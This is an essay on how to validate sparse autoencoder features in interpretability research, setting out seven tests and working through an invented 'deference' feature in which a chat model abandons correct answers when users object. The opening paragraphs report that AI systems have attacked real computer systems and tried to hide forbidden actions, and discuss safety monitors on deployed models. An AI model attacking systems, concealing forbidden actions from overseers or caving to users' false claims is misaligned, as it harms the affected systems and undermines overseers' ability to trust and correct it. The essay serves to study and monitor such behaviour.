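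Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and the team wants to find out why.

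Monitoring a model and explaining an incident need different evidence. A monitor has to predict unwanted behaviour on new inputs, and the team can measure how often it fails. To explain an incident, the team has to show what caused one particular action. Predicting other actions well doesn't show this, so the team would also need to change the suspected cause and check whether the model still acts the same way. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier. Tools that do this already support monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

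## Which tests should a discovery pass, and in what order?

The order of tests matters because some use up data that others need. If researchers have already searched a set of conversations for a feature, they can't later use the same conversations as new data. Other tests are only worth running after a quicker one has succeeded. For example, there is no point in training ten more sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to confirm a feature if the search finds equally good features when the labels are shuffled.

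*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies a short sequence of tests to dictionary features from a particle physics model. A feature that fires unusually often on a concept starts as a "candidate". It becomes "validated" if it does better than matched control features, and "causal" if it also passes tests in which the researchers intervene on it. The table gives a longer sequence, including tests that many medical subtypes failed or were never given.

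| Test | What to run | What counts as failure | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Held-out data | Set some data aside and write down the analysis before searching the rest | The result disappears in the data set aside | A correlation of 0.99 between brain and symptoms fell to 0.07 in left-out patients |
| 2. Null model | Repeat the whole procedure, including any selection, where the structure can't exist | The null gives equally good results | Descriptions can fit features from randomised networks as well as those from trained ones |
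| 3. Simpler structure | Compare groups with a continuum, or a feature with a graded signal or subspace | The simpler description predicts just as well | Many autism subtypes only rank people by severity |
| 4. Re-derivation | Repeat the discovery with new seeds, new data and another dictionary size | Nothing similar appears | Clustering European sepsis patients afresh gave an adjusted Rand index of only 0.21–0.27 with the original phenotypes |
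| 5. Re-assignment | Apply the fixed groups or feature to new kinds of cases | They no longer pick out the same thing | A "living room" feature did not fire on the French phrase |
| 6. Prediction | Predict an outcome that played no part in the discovery | A simple baseline predicts it as well | Probes built from SAE features seldom beat logistic regression |
| 7. Intervention | Change the feature, or compare treatments within each group | The effect is missing, or no larger than for matched controls | Features with clear meanings gave only partial control of GPT-2 Small |

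When a discovery fails a test, researchers can often keep a narrower claim, as in the following invented example.

### An invented deference feature

Suppose a chat model answers a question correctly, the user wrongly objects, and the model replies again. A researcher has 800 such conversations, and in half of them the model abandons its correct answer. One of the 16,384 features in the researcher's SAE fires more strongly during the objection in those conversations, and its automatically generated description is "deference to the user". The researcher claims that the model has a deferential mode and that this feature marks it.

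**Held-out data.** Before searching, the researcher set 400 conversations aside and wrote down how to choose the feature and what would count as failure. In the 400 conversations used for the search, the feature's correlation with giving in is 0.42, while the best of 16,384 unrelated features would reach about 0.20 by chance. In the conversations set aside, the correlation is 0.36, so the feature passes.

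A written plan also makes it harder to leave out disappointing results. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compared features from separately trained SAEs on vision networks. It specified three comparisons in advance and reported all of them. The first succeeded in all three settings. The second succeeded in only one, by a margin of one pair of features in 2,560. The third gave no result because the available labels named too few features.

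**Null model.** In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar check for neural networks, which is to run the whole analysis on randomised versions as well. If B is the number of null runs, the p-value is

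p = (1 + number of null runs that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 null runs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Our researcher first shuffles the labels and repeats the search 99 times. The best correlation from each search is between 0.17 and 0.25, below the original feature's 0.42, so p = 0.01. This shows that the feature is related to giving in, but not that the network has learned anything relevant. The researcher therefore randomises the weights of 20 copies of the model, trains an SAE on each, and looks for the feature that best predicts when the original model gave in. In the conversations set aside, these features have correlations of 0.12 to 0.27. The original feature passes again (p = 0.048), but by a smaller margin than one might expect, because even a random network carries information about the user's words, and the model gives in more often to objections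 that contain phrases like "I'm a doctor".

The feature's description scores 0.85 for auto-interpretability, but descriptions of features from the randomised networks average 0.82, so the researcher can't use the score as evidence that the network learned the feature.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists nulls that take less compute, such as randomly rotating a layer's activations. For an SAE, this rotation is useful only if the researcher keeps the original SAE, because a new one trained on the rotated activations could recover the same sparse code.

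Korznikov and colleagues give a protocol for claims about a whole SAE design, in an appendix to their paper:

1. Train the three baselines with frozen or nearly frozen parts alongside the new design, with the same data and settings. The fully frozen decoder should have random directions that match the spread of the activations, while the other two baselines start from uniformly random ones.
2. Score the new design and all three baselines on whichever measures are supposed to show that its features are meaningful.
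3. Use several seeds where feasible, to check that the differences are stable.
4. Read the difference on each measure separately, without combining them into a single pass or fail.

This is a good minimum, but it sets no threshold for how large a difference should be and can't show whether any particular feature is real.

Null models can also show that a test is worthless. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines a common test for simplified models of physical systems, which checks whether the model can predict its own future. A "model" that turned every state into zero passed this test for 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

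**Simpler structure.** A deferential mode should be either on or off. To test this, the researcher has raters grade how far each reply gives in, from 0 to 10. How strongly the feature fires explains 16% of the variance in the grades. Whether it fires above or below average explains only 10%, and adding this on/off label to the firing strength doesn't improve the prediction. We would expect this result if firing strength followed a bell curve and we split it at the average. The feature fails this test, so the researcher stops calling it a "mode".

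We can also test whether an SAE's features reflect anything beyond the variances and correlations of the activations. Li trained SAEs on Gaussian data with the same variances and correlations as the real activations. In one setting, these SAEs used 376 active features per token and left 7.4% of the variance unexplained, while SAEs trained on the real activations used 76 and left 4.5%. The real activations therefore have sparse structure that the Gaussian data lack, although this doesn't show that each feature is correct.

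**Re-derivation.** Agelink van Rentergem and colleagues note that the best test for confirming a subtype is often a poor one for refuting it. Recovering a dictionary feature with a new seed is easy, so failure counts against the feature, but recovering it with new text or another dictionary size is harder and gives stronger evidence that the feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a feature that fails with new seeds may still belong to a recurring subspace.

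Two features with similar directions can still fire on different inputs, so researchers should also compare their effects. Li removed a feature from a vision network, separately removed its closest match from another SAE, and compared the changes in the network's output:

error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change from removing the original feature and δ′ is the change from removing its match. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of δ. Depending on the setting, 12%, 41% or 70% of pairs passed. In the setting with the lowest rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their directions and encoder weights both had cosines above 0.7. No feature passed when Li matched it to an SAE with random directions, and only 1 of 5,120 pairs passed when the second SAE came from Gaussian data. These are strong controls, but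 all the trained SAEs in a setting used the same images, so the results provide little evidence about new data.

The invented deference feature passes these tests. All five SAEs trained from new seeds have a feature with a similar direction, and in four of them, removing that feature has nearly the same effect as removing the original. An SAE trained on different text also has a matching feature. An SAE with 65,536 features splits the original into one feature for claims of expertise and one for angry insistence. Removing both has about the same effect as removing the original, though neither closely resembles deference.

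**Re-assignment.** The researcher collects 400 conversations in which users object politely, and applies the original feature without choosing or adjusting anything. The model still gives in 40% of the time, but the feature's correlation with giving in is only 0.04, which is within the range expected by chance, so the feature fails the test. It seems to respond to forceful objections, which often lead the model to give in, rather than to deference itself.

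**Prediction.** In 400 new conversations like the original ones, the researcher tries to predict whether the model will later repeat the user's false claim. The feature predicts this with an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.65 for a count of forceful phrases and 0.78 for logistic regression on all the neurons. The feature fails this test too, since counting phrases works about as well and doesn't require an SAE.

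**Intervention.** The feature passes this test. When the researcher removes it in the same 400 conversations, the share in which the model gives in falls from 50% to 42%. Removing any of 20 control features with similar firing rates and strengths changes the share by no more than two percentage points. Removing the direction found by logistic regression lowers it to 25%, which confirms that the test can detect a larger effect.

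This last check matters because an intervention can miss real effects. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a test of SAE features strongly associated with particular next tokens. Removing a feature harmed the prediction of its own token more than other predictions in 45% of 405 cases, compared with 0.5% for matched controls. In the smaller of the two models, the test detected 90% of directions built to have such an effect. In the larger model, it often gave the wrong result for these directions, so a failure there is hard to interpret. Activating features where they were normally silent supported 65% of them, more than removing them did. Networks can also have backup pathways, so removing a feature may have no effect even if the network normally uses it.

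At most, the researcher can claim that the invented feature responds in a graded way to forceful objections in conversations like these, that similar features appear in other SAEs trained on the same network, and that the feature makes the model somewhat more likely to abandon a correct answer. The researcher can't call it a deference feature or conclude from its inactivity that the model is standing firm. If the researcher had stopped testing after the null model, the original claim would have looked quite convincing.

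### Using the autism checklist on networks

Most items on the autism researchers' checklist have a rough equivalent for SAEs.

| Checklist item | Closest equivalent for an SAE |
|---|---|
| Cross-method replication | Use another SAE design, or a different kind of method |
| Subtype separation | Measure how distinct a feature is from its nearest neighbours in the dictionary |
| Independent replication | Train on new text, or on a network trained again from scratch |
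| Temporal stability | None for a finished network |
| External validation | Compare the feature with human labels it was not chosen to match |
| Parallel validation | Train separate SAEs on two random halves of a layer's neurons |
| Predictive validation | Predict what the network will do later in the text |
| Preregistration | Write down the predictions before the analysis |

Temporal stability has no direct equivalent because a network's weights don't change after training. Researchers can compare versions saved during training, or before and after fine-tuning, but then the network has changed. As with patients, a feature's disappearance is more worrying when the two versions were saved close together than when they are very different.

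The checklist has no item for null models or interventions, and no separate item for comparing subtypes with a continuum. The reviewers counted studies that made this comparison under cross-method replication, although running two clustering methods tests something quite different. They describe the checklist as a set of considerations rather than a test of quality, and say that not every item is needed in every context.

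### How networks differ from patients

Interpretability researchers have some large advantages over medical researchers. A doctor can't give the same patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment, so a trial compares groups of patients. Interpretability researchers can run the same conversation through a network with and without a feature and see what changes. They can also retrain the network or randomise its weights, whereas medical researchers can only simulate patients without subtypes. These advantages make it harder to justify leaving out null models and interventions.

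Agreement between SAEs with different seeds is weaker evidence than agreement between hospitals, because the SAEs are usually trained on the same network. A network retrained from different starting weights would be more like a second hospital. Its neurons wouldn't correspond to those of the first network, so researchers would have to compare when features fire or what they do, rather than their directions. Claims about language models in general need this evidence, but a company doesn't need it to understand one particular model.

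A dictionary also contains far more discoveries than a set of disease subtypes. If one of four depression biotypes is false, a quarter of the theory is wrong, but a dictionary with thousands of overlapping features can be useful even if some are false, as long as users know roughly how many.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to control this error rate among 512 features of a small Pythia model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Each feature received an artificial "knockoff" with similar correlations to the other features but no link of its own to whether a review was positive. An irrelevant feature should be as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of knockoffs that win by a wide margin therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant features do so:

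estimated false share = (1 + knockoffs that win by at least t) / (features that win by at least t)

Enkhbayar chose the smallest margin t that kept this share at or below 10%, which selected 129 features. If the method's assumptions hold, on average at most about 13 of them should be false.

The assumptions are doubtful here, because the knockoffs came from a Gaussian distribution, whereas a feature's firing is never negative and is often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of features represent noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow, because a feature for commas could be real and have nothing to do with sentiment. The method is still a promising way to quantify false associations, and researchers could use interventions to check a random sample of the selected features.

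Whether it is acceptable for 10% of the features to be false depends on the use. Someone who reads 129 features for ideas would lose a little time on a dozen false ones. But if one feature is the main evidence that a model lied, a one-in-ten chance that it is false is very high, and the researcher should test that feature individually.

### What the tests cost and when to skip them

Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train each SAE. At that rate, the 20 SAEs for the randomised networks in the invented example would take 240 hours. Their protocol requires four SAEs per seed, so it would take 144 hours with three seeds. Shuffling labels takes far less compute because researchers can reuse the recorded activations. Removing a single feature also takes little compute, so someone with only one candidate could reasonably try removing it before training more SAEs.

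Researchers can also screen features before testing them fully. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that six statistics from a single training run predict which features will return with other seeds, with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. About 64% of features were stable when 64 could fire at once, but almost none were when 256 could. Li found that comparing what two features add at the layer where they fire predicted the result of the full output test for about 99% of pairs. Li added this rule after seeing the main results, but it also worked well on new images. These shortcuts are good for deciding which features to test, but they can't replace the tests, because the features in one of Li's pairs were similar at that layer but repeatedly had different effects on the output.

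*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses. That seems right for most of the seven tests, as long as researchers call their findings candidates. The exception is setting data aside, which takes little effort and is the only step they can't add after searching all the data. Shuffling the labels is also worth doing at this stage, because it could save weeks of work on a feature that chance alone would have produced.
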